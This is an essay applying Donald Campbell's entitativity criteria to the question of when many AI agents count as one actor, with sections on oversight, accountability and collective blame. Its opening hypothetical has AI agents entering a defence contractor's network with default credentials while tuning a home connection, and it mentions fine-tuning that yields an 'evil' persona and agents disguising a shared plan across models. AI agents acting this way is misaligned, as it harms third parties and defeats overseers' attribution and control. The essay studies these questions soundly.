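# Campbell's entitativity criteria and the question of when many AI agents count as one

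## What there is to count when AI agents work together

Entitativity is the degree to which a collection of individuals is a single entity, or looks like one to an observer. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term in 1958 to ask when people form a group, and he proposed four criteria: common fate, similarity, proximity and good form. Companies now run AI systems that raise the same question. These systems are made up of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task by using software tools. A single system may have hundreds or thousands of agents, and many may be copies of one another. Anyone who has to supervise the system, or work out who caused some harm, needs to know whether to treat it as one actor or as many.

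*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of counting AI agents with a story set in 2030. The app for Claude, Anthropic's AI system, offers to speed up a user's slow home internet, and the user taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service that runs on GPT-7, an imagined future OpenAI model. A cluster of agents running on Qwen, a small and cheap Chinese model, probes the router and surveys nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa, which manages the devices in the house, coordinates with the rest, and after twenty minutes it reports that connectivity can improve by 60 per cent.

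Three months later, two FBI agents come to the house. The house has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which one or more of the AI systems entered with default credentials. The FBI agents call this unauthorised access to government systems, a felony. The owner asks Claude to investigate. It turns out that the Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and passed data back to the Claudes and the GPTs, which then worked out configurations together. Something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routings, and nobody claims it.

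Arbel and colleagues set the crime aside and ask how many AI actors the story contains. The Claudes could count as one actor, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. The GPT-7 agents run on another company's model, but they may have worked closely enough with the Claudes to be counted with them. The Qwens might be only appendages of whatever actor the others formed.

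### From model to swarm

AI agents are hard to count partly because "an AI" can refer to several things. One is the *model*, a trained AI system defined by its architecture (the layout of the computation) and its weights (the numbers set by training). Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe it in *Where is the Mind?* as an abstract function. It does not change during a conversation, and it does nothing until a computer runs it.

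An *instance* is one running use of a model, with its own context and memory. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish the physical instance, a processor running the model at a given time, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. In practice, the two rarely correspond one to one. Successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, an example Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers, and one processor may handle many conversations in parallel. The virtual sense is the useful one, so instances can't be counted by counting machines.

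The *context* is the text an instance can work with at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results its tools have returned. *Memory* is whatever the instance has saved elsewhere and can read back. Steps within a single context are densely connected, because the model draws on stored internal results from every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) as well as on the words themselves. Beckmann and Butlin calculate the number of connections for Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards. At the 101st token, each prediction draws on 64,000 streams of information, from 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers across 100 earlier positions, and each stream carries a signal of 128 numbers. They offer this as a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that even within one conversation the links between steps are too thin to sustain a persisting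 individual.

Two instances of an AI model that start separately are usually linked only by having the same weights and being able to exchange text. Arbel and colleagues point out that someone who copies an agent may copy only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation up to that point. In the last case, the copies also share a history up to the moment of copying, after which they continue separately.

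A *persona* is a stable character or set of dispositions that a model adopts in a context. Developers train their models towards a default persona, typically a helpful assistant, but instructions can call up others. The number of personas need not match the number of instances. One product can produce many personas. *Agent Swarm*, a product guide from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a demonstration in which twenty "writer" agents rewrote the novel *The Three-Body Problem* in twenty literary styles, from Virginia Woolf's to Kafka's. Instances that have never communicated can also share a persona. Beckmann and Butlin discuss experiments in which researchers trained models further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and found that this pushed the models into a broadly coherent "evil" persona in unrelated contexts.

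Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as "the AI". *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, mentions six ways researchers have framed an AI self: as the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, or the system that includes the software around the model.

An *agent* is an instance, or several working together, that pursues a task by taking actions with tools. Engineers define agents more plainly. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes them as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". For example, a model might search the web, use the results to choose its next search, and continue until it determines that the task is done. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called its *subagents*. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude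 Code* compares subagents to browser tabs because each is an isolated instance with its own context, and only its result returns to the main session. Since the first definition covers both single instances and groups working together, an orchestrator with ten subagents can be counted as eleven agents or, if they work together on one task, as one.

The word *swarm* is used loosely for many agents that work on one task or are in contact with one another. Moonshot AI uses it for an orchestrator and the subagents it creates. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a page for users of its coding tool Antigravity, describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, with a verifier to check their work. The introduction to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), a sceptical essay, uses it for any large number of agents working in parallel. The word does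 not imply that the agents are one actor, though it is easily read that way.

### How one request becomes many processes

Anthropic's account of its Research feature, from June 2025, shows the multiplication step by step. A user types a single question. Then:

1. A lead agent analyses the question, plans an approach, and saves the plan to memory, because its context holds only 200,000 tokens and the system cuts off anything beyond that.
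2. The lead agent creates subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an output format and guidance on tools.
3. Each subagent searches the web in its own context, judges what it finds, and returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and, if they leave gaps, creates more subagents.
5. A separate citation agent goes through the finished report and matches claims to sources.

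A single answer to a user may come from half a dozen or more instances, which need not run on the same model. In Anthropic's internal tests, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 with subagents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. The subagents in that design could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not steer them while they worked. An early version of the system sometimes created fifty subagents for a simple question.

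Later designs loosened the hierarchy. Anthropic also offers "agent teams", an experimental option in its programming tool Claude Code, in which each teammate is a full, separate session. Teammates take tasks from a shared list, message one another directly, and may run on different models. They don't inherit the lead's conversation history. Once a user has turned the option on, a team can form without the user asking for one, because Claude sometimes names a subagent and a named subagent starts as a teammate, so the user may not know how many agents are working.

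The number of agents that can work on one task has grown quickly. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, could direct up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls on one task, according to the company's *Kimi K2.5*. The version of 20 April raised the limits to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls. One user request, to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, produced the full 300.

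It would be a mistake to read much into such a number, as Moonshot AI's training method makes clear. The company trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen. The reward had three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success at the task. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, because orchestrators in training tended to fall back on doing everything in a single agent. $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks, because an orchestrator could otherwise earn the parallelism reward by creating subagents with nothing sensible to do. Moonshot AI reduced both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero during training. The resulting orchestrator splits up work where that saves time. If it creates three hundred subagents, we can conclude that the job divided well, but not whether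 the subagents have three hundred aims or one.

The largest example so far comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a solution to a famous open problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The group that found it had on the order of 10,000 agents working at a time and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages during the work on that problem.

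It is not entirely clear what the figure of 10,000 agents counts. OpenAI ran several groups, gave them different versions of the problem, and let agents communicate only within their own group. After a while the staff used another AI tool, Codex, to gather the most useful insights from each group and add them to new prompts, including prompts to the group that succeeded. Nearly 100 agents had earlier spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations, and OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Partway through, OpenAI also changed the agents' weights by moving them to a further trained version of the model. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. One could credit the proof to the final group, to all the groups, or to the whole effort, including its human organisers. The choice hardly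 matters for a theorem, but someone would have to make it if 10,000 agents had broken into a hospital's network.

### Oversight and accountability

Someone counting agents might have either of two jobs. *Oversight* is watching, authorising, correcting and stopping agents before or while they act. *Accountability* is assigning the duty to answer for an act and its consequences afterwards. The unit that suits one job may not suit the other. An overseer needs something that exists at the moment of action and is within reach, such as a process to pause or a permission to withhold. Accountability requires something that will still exist months later and can pay or change its behaviour. In the home-network story, an overseer could reasonably have monitored the Qwen agents while they were probing the router, but by the time the FBI arrived there was nothing left of them to hold to account.

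Oversight alone may require more than one way of counting agents. In Anthropic's agent teams, a teammate's requests for permission appear in the lead's session, where the user approves them, so authorisation happens in one place for the whole team. But the user can also stop one teammate and leave the others running. If the team deleted the wrong files, most people would hold the user responsible, or possibly Anthropic, rather than the teammate or the team.

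Arbel and colleagues divide accountability further, into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity connects each AI action to a human *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Thick identity sorts the AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise those units. Jack Balkin, a legal scholar whom they cite as an opponent, holds that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. On that view, thin identity would be enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that principals often cannot foresee or monitor what their agents do, and that penalising the principal will then fail to prevent the harm. They propose a new sort of corporation, owned by people and run by AI. The disagreement depends on whether AI agents have goals stable enough for a penalty to affect what they do. If they do not, thick identity loses most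 of its practical importance, but an overseer would still have to decide what to switch off.

Either job can go wrong in two ways. A *merging error* treats separate agents as one. A *splitting error* treats one collective agent as many unconnected ones. A collective agent is a group whose joint behaviour is well predicted by treating it as a single goal-directed agent. Arbel and colleagues' example of the twins Anna and Betty illustrates both errors. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, a system that cannot tell them apart makes a merging error when it punishes Anna for Betty's acts, and Betty carries on as before. If both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing Anna alone is a splitting error. Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, or hand Betty her property before a court can seize it, and the twins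 will go on pursuing the same ends through whichever of them is free.

Both mistakes are easy to make with AI agents. Suspending every Claude instance because one of them authorised a bad routing would probably be a merging error. Shutting down a single Qwen agent while the rest of its cluster continued the same job would be a splitting error if the cluster was working as one.

### Why look to the psychology of groups

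People already talk about large numbers of agents as one thing, but they are inconsistent about which thing. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits "AI" with solving Navier–Stokes, while the opening sentence credits a group of 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* first identifies the solver as a start-up and, a sentence later, as the start-up's internal model. Nobody is misled by this in a news story, but the same habits of speech will influence whom people blame when the news is of a crime.

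Campbell asked when we are justified in talking about a group as a single entity, so his criteria are an obvious candidate for deciding when many AI agents count as one. They are also practical, because they concern outward features that an overseer can often observe, such as how alike the members are and whether the same things happen to them. Goals are much harder to observe. Arbel and colleagues note that hardly anyone can read an AI system's goals from its weights, so observers have to infer them from behaviour. They add that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. An outward criterion could give the wrong answer in those cases.

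Campbell was asking about people, and it is clear how many people there are even when it is unclear whether they form a group. With AI agents, one has to decide whether the members are instances, personas or agents before asking whether they form a unit, and the answer under Campbell's criteria may differ for each.

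## Campbell's four criteria for a group as an entity

Campbell set out his criteria in *Common Fate, Similarity, and Other Indices* (1958), which defends the view that groups are real. Unlike psychologists, who study persons, sociologists faced the suspicion that they were studying nothing beyond the individuals, because a committee or a crowd lacks the boundary that skin gives a person.

*Five (plus or minus one)*, by Stocks, Lopez-Perez and colleagues, traces Campbell's question partly to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who likened societies to organisms. From the 1920s onwards, the psychologist Floyd Allport accused writers on groups of mistaking abstractions for things. *Toward an Empirical Concept of Group* (Sandelands and St. Clair, 1993) gives examples of this habit: people say that a nation declares war or that a college plays football.

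Campbell replied that we infer the unity of physical objects too. We take a stone, a rat or a teacup to be one thing because of how its parts relate. The two sides of a teacup have the same glaze, touch each other, and rise together when somebody lifts the handle. We make this inference too quickly to notice, except with groups, where the evidence is thinner. Social entities are, in Campbell's words, "less solid, less multiply confirmed, of less sharp boundaries, and less hard".

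On this account, a group differs from a stone only in the degree to which it is an entity. Campbell called this degree entitativity, which he defined in a footnote as "the degree of having the nature of an entity, of having real existence". He apologised for adding another suffix to *entitative*, which was already three-quarters suffix.

### The criteria and their origin

Campbell took the criteria from Gestalt psychology, a school that Max Wertheimer, Wolfgang Köhler and others founded in Germany in the early twentieth century. They studied how people come to see separate elements, such as dots on a page, as a whole. Campbell replaced the dots with people:

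- *Common fate*: people who move in the same direction, or who otherwise change together over successive observations, are more likely to look like parts of one group. A patch of dots hidden among other dots becomes visible as soon as it starts to move as a block.
- *Similarity*: people who resemble one another are more likely to look like parts of one group.
- *Proximity*: people who are close together are more likely to look like parts of one group.
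- *Pregnance*: people who form part of a spatial pattern, such as a ring or a marching column, tend to look like parts of one group. The word is an English form of the German *Prägnanz*, and Campbell also called this criterion good figure.

Common fate is the only one of the four criteria that always requires watching the group over time. A single photograph can show that people are alike, close together or standing in a ring.

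Later writers usually repeat these four, but Campbell named others. Aguiar, Chodrow and Ugander (2025), in *The illusion of households as entities in social networks*, find five criteria in his paper: proximity, similarity, common fate, internal diffusion, and reflection or resistance to intrusion. Internal diffusion means that whatever reaches one part spreads to the rest, as heat spreads through a stone or news through a family. A stone resists intrusion when it stops a finger or reflects light. A rough social equivalent is a group that breaks off a private conversation when a stranger walks up. The most direct way to check for either property is to interfere, for instance by giving one member a piece of news and seeing who else acts on it.

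### Why the criteria have to agree

The phrase "less multiply confirmed" is central to Campbell's argument. We can see and feel the edge of a table, and if we rap on it, the sound comes from the same place. The philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981) uses this example in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* to explain why we trust that the table is there. Hardly any illusion could fool all the senses in the same way at once. Wimsatt calls a result *robust* if several independent methods lead to it, and he credits Campbell with proposing the same standard for social groups.

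Wimsatt borrows some arithmetic from reliability engineering to show why independent support helps. If each of $m$ independent methods fails with probability $p_0$, the probability that they all fail together is

$$p = p_0^{\,m}$$

If each of three criteria wrongly groups two strangers one time in five, and the errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same pair only one time in 125.

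Campbell wrote that illusions occur "when boundaries diagnosed by one means fail to show up by other expected checks". An *illusion of entitativity* is perceived unity without an underlying shared goal, control or communication. A failed check is a reason to suspect that the unity is illusory, but it does not prove it.

Wimsatt's example of a multiply confirmed group comes from Martha McClintock's 1971 study of 135 women in college dormitories. Their menstrual cycles began at random times and, after several months, fell into 17 synchronised groups. The women in each group were those who spent the most time together, so one could identify a woman's group from either her cycle or a chart of her social contacts. Later studies have mostly failed to find such synchrony, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about menstrual cycles.

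Agreement between methods can mislead if they are not really independent, because they may share an error. Wimsatt also warns against attributing too much to a unit with very clear boundaries, such as a person. Social scientists are tempted to use individuals to explain what belongs to a larger system, which is one way to make a splitting error.

### Six people in a station hall

Suppose a camera records six people in a station hall at ten moments. At each moment, every person is either walking towards the platforms (P), the shops (S) or the ticket office (T), or standing still (–).

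| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | – | S | S | – | P | P | – | P | P |
| Bo | – | – | S | S | S | P | P | – | P | P |
| Cy | – | – | S | – | – | P | P | – | P | P |
| Dee | T | T | – | – | P | – | – | P | P | P |
| Eli | T | – | – | – | P | – | – | P | P | S |
| Fay | S | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S | T |

Campbell called his criteria "metrics", but Aguiar and colleagues point out that he used the word colloquially and attached no quantities to it. Anyone who wants a number therefore has to choose a measure. A simple one for common fate is the share of moments at which two people do the same thing:

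$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\left[m_i(t) = m_j(t)\right]$$

Here $m_i(t)$ is what person $i$ is doing at moment $t$, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two people match and 0 when they don't. Ada and Bo differ only at moment 5, so they score 0.9. The full set of scores is:

| | Bo | Cy | Dee | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bo | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
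| Cy | | | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dee | | | | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Eli | | | | | 0.0 |

No pair scores between 0.3 and 0.8. If we link every pair that scores above a cut-off in that gap, say 0.5, we get a group of three (Ada, Bo and Cy), a group of two (Dee and Eli), and Fay alone.

The camera also shows that Ada, Bo and Cy stay within two metres of one another the whole time and wear jackets from the same hockey club. At moment 8 they stand in a ring, facing inwards. Dee and Eli are never within twenty metres of each other. Dee wears a suit. Eli, a ticket inspector, wears the same railway uniform as Fay, who is sweeping the floor at the far end of the hall.

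All four criteria group Ada, Bo and Cy together. Only common fate groups Dee and Eli, who moved together because they were following the same departures board. An observer who relied on movement alone would have wrongly reported them as a second group. Similarity also pairs Eli with Fay because they wear the same uniform. The uniform correctly shows that they share an employer, but not that they are doing anything together in the hall.

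The agreement of all four criteria makes the case for the three friends look a little stronger than it is. People who stay within two metres of one another while crossing a hall can hardly avoid moving the same way, so proximity and common fate are partly the same evidence here. If those two criteria were always wrong together, the one chance in 125 would rise to one in 25. The jackets are more independent evidence, because strangers could walk side by side in any clothes.

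The measure wrongly counts standing still as a match, so two travellers asleep on benches at opposite ends of the hall would score a perfect 1.0. A more careful version would compare each score with the score expected for unconnected people in the same hall. An observer could also test for internal diffusion by telling Ada, out of the others' hearing, that the train now leaves from another platform. If Bo and Cy turn round as well, the news has probably passed between them. Telling Dee would not affect what Eli does.

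### Causes of perceived unity, or evidence of real unity

Many psychologists treat the criteria as cues that lead an observer to see a group, rather than as evidence about the people themselves, which is how we used them for the people in the hall. In *A Group By Any Other Name*, Hamilton, Sherman and Castelli (2002) use "entitativity" for the perception that some bond makes an aggregate of individuals into a group, and they take Campbell's paper to be about how people infer that bond from the available cues. On this reading, similarity causes observers to perceive unity, and whether the people really form a unit is a separate question. Stocks and colleagues likewise take Campbell to be asking why people perceive only some assemblages as groups.

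Wimsatt takes the criteria as evidence of real unity. He reads Campbell's proposal as a method for recognising entities, and sees "nothing sacred" about using human perception to do it. Instruments, surveys and medical records would serve just as well if their results coincided. Aguiar and colleagues also use the criteria to decide whether a group of people may count as one, without asking whether anyone sees it that way.

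Campbell's text gives some support both to the view that entitativity is an impression and to the view that it is a real property of groups. He worded the criteria in terms of what people are likely to perceive, and he took them from a theory of perception. Hamilton and colleagues add that he defined entitativity only in a footnote and reported no research evidence, which left later psychologists free to define and measure it in quite different ways. But when they quote the footnote, they stop at "the nature of an entity" and omit "of having real existence", a phrase that is hard to reconcile with the idea that he meant only an impression. His remarks on illusions are even harder to reconcile with that idea, since an observer can be wrong about a group only if there is a fact about it that doesn't depend on the observer's impression.

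The two readings differ less than they seem to if perception is usually reliable. Campbell became known for evolutionary epistemology, the view that our ways of knowing are products of selection. On that view, we tend to group things that move together because such things usually do belong together. A cue that causes us to see unity is then also evidence of unity, though it can mislead us. This seems the best way to make sense of the whole paper, in which Campbell began with perception but aimed to show that groups are real.

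### Sandelands and St. Clair's objections

Sandelands and St. Clair also wanted to defend the reality of groups, but they thought Campbell's concept was the wrong way to do it. They read him as giving up the question of whether groups exist and asking only how people perceive them. They made two objections.

One argument is that nobody can infer a whole from its parts, because recognising something as a part requires already knowing the whole. A pair of drawings from the psychologist Stephen Palmer illustrates this. The same few simple shapes make up a face in one drawing and a meaningless collection in the other. A small circle is an eye only if it is in a face, so we can't have worked out that there was a face by first finding the eyes. By the same argument, we can't know that certain people are parts of a group unless we already know about the group.

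The best reply is that Campbell can start from persons instead of *members*, because we can tell persons apart without knowing anything about their groups. The scores in the station hall covered all fifteen pairs, including those that turned out to have nothing to do with each other, so the calculation produced membership without assuming it. The comparison with a face fails here because Ada is still a person when she leaves her friends, whereas a circle is an eye only as part of a face.

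Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien (2026), in *Teams Without Teams*, show that the same approach can work on a large scale. They studied 52,437 medical articles on the English Wikipedia, with more than ten million edits by humans. For each article in each month, they measured how far the editing looked like teamwork, rather than assuming that the editors were a team. Their measure of coordination, for example, is the share of edits that come within a set time after an edit by somebody else. They measured interdependence by how far people build on or change one another's contributions. The editors of an article could work much like a team in one month and hardly at all like one in another.

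The reply only partly answers the objection. Baillie-Dawe and colleagues did not assume there was a team, but they had to choose the article as the place to look for one. In the station example, someone chose the hall, the ten moments, and which clothes counted as similar. The objection applies more strongly to pregnance than to the other criteria, because a ring is a property of several people at once and an observer has to see the arrangement before deciding who belongs to it. The reply also works only where the individuals are easy to tell apart beforehand, which is true of people but not of everything one might count.

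The other objection is that the concept confuses being a group with being seen as one. Sandelands and St. Clair say that to study something scientifically, we must assume it exists independently of whoever is studying it. If a group is an entity only because people perceive it as one, the study of groups becomes a study of observers' perceptions.

This complaint is fair to anyone who treats observers' ratings as measurements of the group. It is less fair to Campbell, whose account of illusions depends on the difference between seeming to be a group and being one. Dee and Eli, for example, looked like a pair on one criterion, but the other criteria did not support that impression. The perceiver reading is also scientific, as long as its users are clear that they are studying the observer, because what people perceive and what they do as a result are facts too.

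Sandelands and St. Clair propose instead that people know group entities directly, through feeling. They quote a member of a Japanese motorcycle gang who described riding with the others as becoming "one flesh", and Montaigne, who wrote that he and his friend could no longer find the seam that joined them. They say such reports only indicate a group entity and are not themselves one. But a feeling of unity can be mistaken, just as a visual impression can, and they offer no second check like the one that exposed Dee and Eli.

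They also argue that a group entity differs in kind from a collection, citing the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who compared the shift into obedience with water turning to ice. Even if some groups change abruptly, that would not count against a graded measure, since temperature is a matter of degree and water still freezes at a particular point.

### What a test could establish

On the perceiver reading, a researcher tests a group by asking people about it. Baillie-Dawe and colleagues observe that such studies generally name the group and then ask respondents how much of a group it is. A high rating shows that these respondents see the group as a unit, and perhaps which cues led them to. It may also help predict how they will treat the members and whom they will blame. It can't show that the members are actually connected, and it remains a correct result about how respondents see the group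 even if the members are not connected.

On the realist reading, the researcher measures the members themselves and checks whether different criteria pick out the same people. If they do, that is evidence of a real boundary, which the researcher should be able to use to predict something not yet measured, such as whether news given to Ada will reach Cy. This agreement is not enough to show that the group has a common purpose or a leader. Cattle running from a fire are alike, close together and moving the same way, but they may have no leader.

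A group may also be a unit for one purpose and not for another, as Aguiar and colleagues show with households. Researchers who map the social networks of villages often merge everyone in a house into a single point with all of their connections. Households meet the criterion of proximity because their members live together, but they meet the criterion of internal diffusion only some of the time. In a 2008 experiment that Aguiar and colleagues review, the political scientist David Nickerson sent canvassers to homes with two registered voters to urge whoever opened the door to vote. About 60 per cent of the effect passed to the other voter. Later work suggests that the effect may have spread more through social pressure than through information.

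Other connections are hardly shared within a household. The anthropologist Cynthia Werner, who studied households in Kazakhstan, found that a wife can benefit from her husband's professional contacts only through him. A researcher might reasonably treat two partners as one when asking whether a reminder to vote will reach both, but would be wrong to do so when asking which of them could find a job through an old colleague.

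## How people come to see many as one, and whom they blame

Most people judge whether a group is a unit by looking at it, without testing it. A passenger in the station hall would see Ada, Bo and Cy together and take them for friends, without first whispering a change of platform to Ada to see whether Bo and Cy turned round. Psychologists have studied what such quick judgements depend on and what follows from them. The consequences are most serious when somebody in the group has done wrong, because observers who see a group as a unit are more willing to blame all its members, including those who did nothing.

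### What makes a collection look like a group

In *Varieties of groups and the perception of group entitativity* (2000), the social psychologist Brian Lickel and his colleagues asked participants in the United States to rate 40 groups on eight properties, including size, duration and the similarity of members, and on how far each group was an entity. Participants then sorted the groups by how alike they seemed. Participants in Poland did the same. Four types emerged in both countries: intimacy groups (such as a family), task groups (a road crew), social categories (left-handed people) and loose associations (the people at a bus stop). In a further study, participants rated their own groups and most valued those they saw as highly entitative.

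Groups of AI agents could fall into more than one of these types. Copies of a model that work for different users and never exchange messages are most like a social category, while an orchestrator and its subagents are most like a task group. An observer who knows only that both are "Claude" may not be able to tell the two groups apart.

Interaction is not among Campbell's four criteria, but later psychologists have made it central. Effron, Kakkar and Cable (2022), in *Consequences of Perceiving Organization Members as a Unified Entity*, explain that researchers now usually measure perceived entitativity by asking people about it. A common questionnaire has six questions about how far a group's members interact, influence one another, have rules, have strong bonds, share knowledge and have common goals. Respondents often cannot know the answers, so they guess from what they have seen or heard.

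A shorter questionnaire asks directly whether the members are a unit. When Effron and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 601 people in three American cities and asked about Uber, the scores correlated at 0.78. People who say a collection looks like one thing generally also believe that its members are in touch with one another and want the same things. Someone under an illusion of entitativity therefore tends to hold false beliefs about the members' goals and communication as well.

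The number of people also affects whether they are seen as one group. Stocks and colleagues showed 77 American students sets of photographs showing one to ten people, and asked at which picture the people stopped looking like separate individuals and became a single group. The average answer was 5.56. Averages for the different sets ranged from 5.18 to 6.13, and were generally lower when the people looked alike and higher when they differed in race and sex. Another 71 students saw the pictures in descending order and marked the point at which the group broke up into individuals, which was 4.48 on average.

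Those averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because students with no firm view would have given much the same result by picking a number near 5.5, the middle of the one-to-ten scale. A third study avoids this problem because its 70 participants rated each picture separately on a scale of increasingly overlapping circles. In most sets, the ratings rose with the number of people pictured, up to five, and then levelled off. They levelled off at six for a set of white men and women, and at eight for the most mixed set.

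In a fourth study, 37 students in England saw up to six stick figures for half a second, then the word "group" in red or blue, and pressed a key to report the colour. They took an average of 853 milliseconds after one to three figures and 630 after four to six. Stocks and colleagues conclude that seeing more figures had already brought the idea of a group to mind. But every trial used the word "group", so we can't tell whether seeing more figures made that word easier to process or made people quicker in general.

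On these results, three hundred subagents are far more than enough to suggest a group by number alone. The effect of similarity is more relevant to AI, since copies of one model can share a name, a logo and a way of writing. However, Stocks and colleagues used only still pictures, and they warn that movement, speech or signs of a common goal might change how many individuals it takes to suggest a group.

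### Unity that comes from appearance

One way to look for illusions of entitativity is to change how some individuals look without changing the connections between them. Psychologists have done this mostly to study stereotypes and prejudice, but their experiments also work as tests for these illusions.

Abelson, Dasgupta and Banaji (1998) showed participants pictures of "greebles", unfamiliar humanoid creatures. Participants judged the greebles more negatively when they were similar rather than dissimilar, and when they were close together rather than scattered. Participants had no past experience with greebles to base this on, so the arrangement of the pictures must have produced the difference.

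Dasgupta, Banaji and Abelson (1999), in *Group entitativity and group perception*, ran two experiments on whether perceived cohesion changes what people believe about a group's visible features and psychological traits. Effron and colleagues cite this work for the finding that space aliens look more threatening when they seem more entitative. People had inferred the aliens' character from their physical likeness to one another.

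Words can have a similar effect. In another of their studies, Abelson and colleagues gave participants a story in which either one person or four people acting together did the same things. Participants primed with the word "they" judged the four people more harshly than the one person, while those primed with "he" did the reverse. Anyone reporting on a system of AI agents has to choose between "it" and "they", and the choice may affect how bad the system's conduct looks.

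The number of actors people see also affects what they think should be done. Abelson and colleagues asked Korean participants about responses to racial insults. Participants preferred an individual response, such as getting angry, when a single waitress snubbed someone, and a collective response, such as a petition, when a gang of white youths shouted taunts.

*Why we sometimes punish the innocent* (Pereira and van Prooijen, 2018) reports the best experiment for separating appearance from real connection, though the experiment was designed for another purpose. Sixty-two students at a Dutch university came to a laboratory, one at a time, for what they thought was a study of learning. Some met three other students who were secretly working with the experimenters. In one version, the three wore ordinary clothes and behaved like strangers; in the other, they wore matching field-hockey sweaters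 and greeted one another as friends. When the experimenter turned his back, one of the three raised his middle finger at him. Participants rated the unity of the three at 5.11 out of 7 when they wore the sweaters and 4.08 when they did not.

The three were equally united in both versions, because they were following one script, under one director, to deceive the participant. Participants who met apparent strangers missed a real conspiracy. Those who met apparent friends saw unity for the wrong reason, since the sweaters and greetings had nothing to do with what held the three together. Appearance can also hide unity among AI agents, which might have different names and run on different companies' models while carrying out a single plan.

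Perceived unity does not always make people hostile. Effron and colleagues cite work by Fraune and colleagues in which people rated trash-collecting robots more positively when the robots seemed more entitative. Effron and colleagues found something similar with companies when they gave 196 Americans an invented news article about Holiday Inn that described its proprietors as either a close team or independent entrepreneurs. Those who read about a close team liked the company slightly more (2.11 against 1.84, on a scale from −3 to 3), apparently because such a team sounded more competent. A repeat with 552 people gave a weaker result, just short of statistical significance.

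Effron and colleagues also use competence to reconcile the results for robots with those for aliens. People who think a group is united expect it to be good at what it does, which is welcome in a helper and frightening in an enemy. If they are right, seeing a swarm of AI agents as united would make it more admirable when it proves a theorem and more alarming when it breaks into a network.

### Blame for people who did nothing

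During the Dutch football cup final in April 2014, a few Ajax supporters threw fireworks onto the field and damaged the stadium. The club was fined 70,000 euros, and none of its supporters could attend matches between Ajax and its opponent in the final for three years. Pereira and van Prooijen use this case to introduce collective punishment, in which an outside authority punishes a whole group for what a few members did.

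Collective blame usually lies behind such a punishment. *How group and perceiver characteristics affect collective blame following counterproductive work behavior* defines it as blaming group members other than those who directly caused the misdeed. According to research reviewed in *Interventions highlighting hypocrisy reduce collective blame of Muslims* (2018), people do this to companies, schools and even loosely affiliated groups. *Vicarious Retribution* describes how some people go further: when a member of their own group is harmed, they take revenge on outsiders who had no part in causing the harm.

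Pereira and van Prooijen tested in three experiments whether perceived unity makes people more willing to punish a group. In the first, 203 people read about a summer camp. Two unidentified teenagers had vandalised a nearby village and stolen from its supermarket. The teenagers at the camp were either strangers whom the organisers had grouped at random or friends from one sports team. Other participants read about a single teenager who had either done the damage or only talked to the villagers. The second experiment, the one with the hockey sweaters, also had a version with a single offender. In the third, 209 people read about a student who copied from a published article into his group's joint assignment. The averages below show support for punishment on a scale from 1 to 7.

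| | Innocent individual | Guilty individual | Group of strangers | Group of friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer camp | 2.23 | 5.57 | 4.20 | 4.78 |
| Laboratory | – | 2.52 | 1.71 | 2.46 |
| Plagiarism | – | – | 4.33 | 4.78 |

In all three experiments, participants were more willing to punish the friends, but the differences were fairly small. The laboratory result was right on the threshold of significance, with only about twenty people in each condition. Participants there may also have expected friends of the offender to object to his gesture, and judged them more harshly for keeping quiet. In the plagiarism story, every student had signed the paper, so the others were not entirely innocent. The friends in every experiment belonged to a sports team, and Pereira and van Prooijen acknowledge that some participants may simply dislike young athletes.

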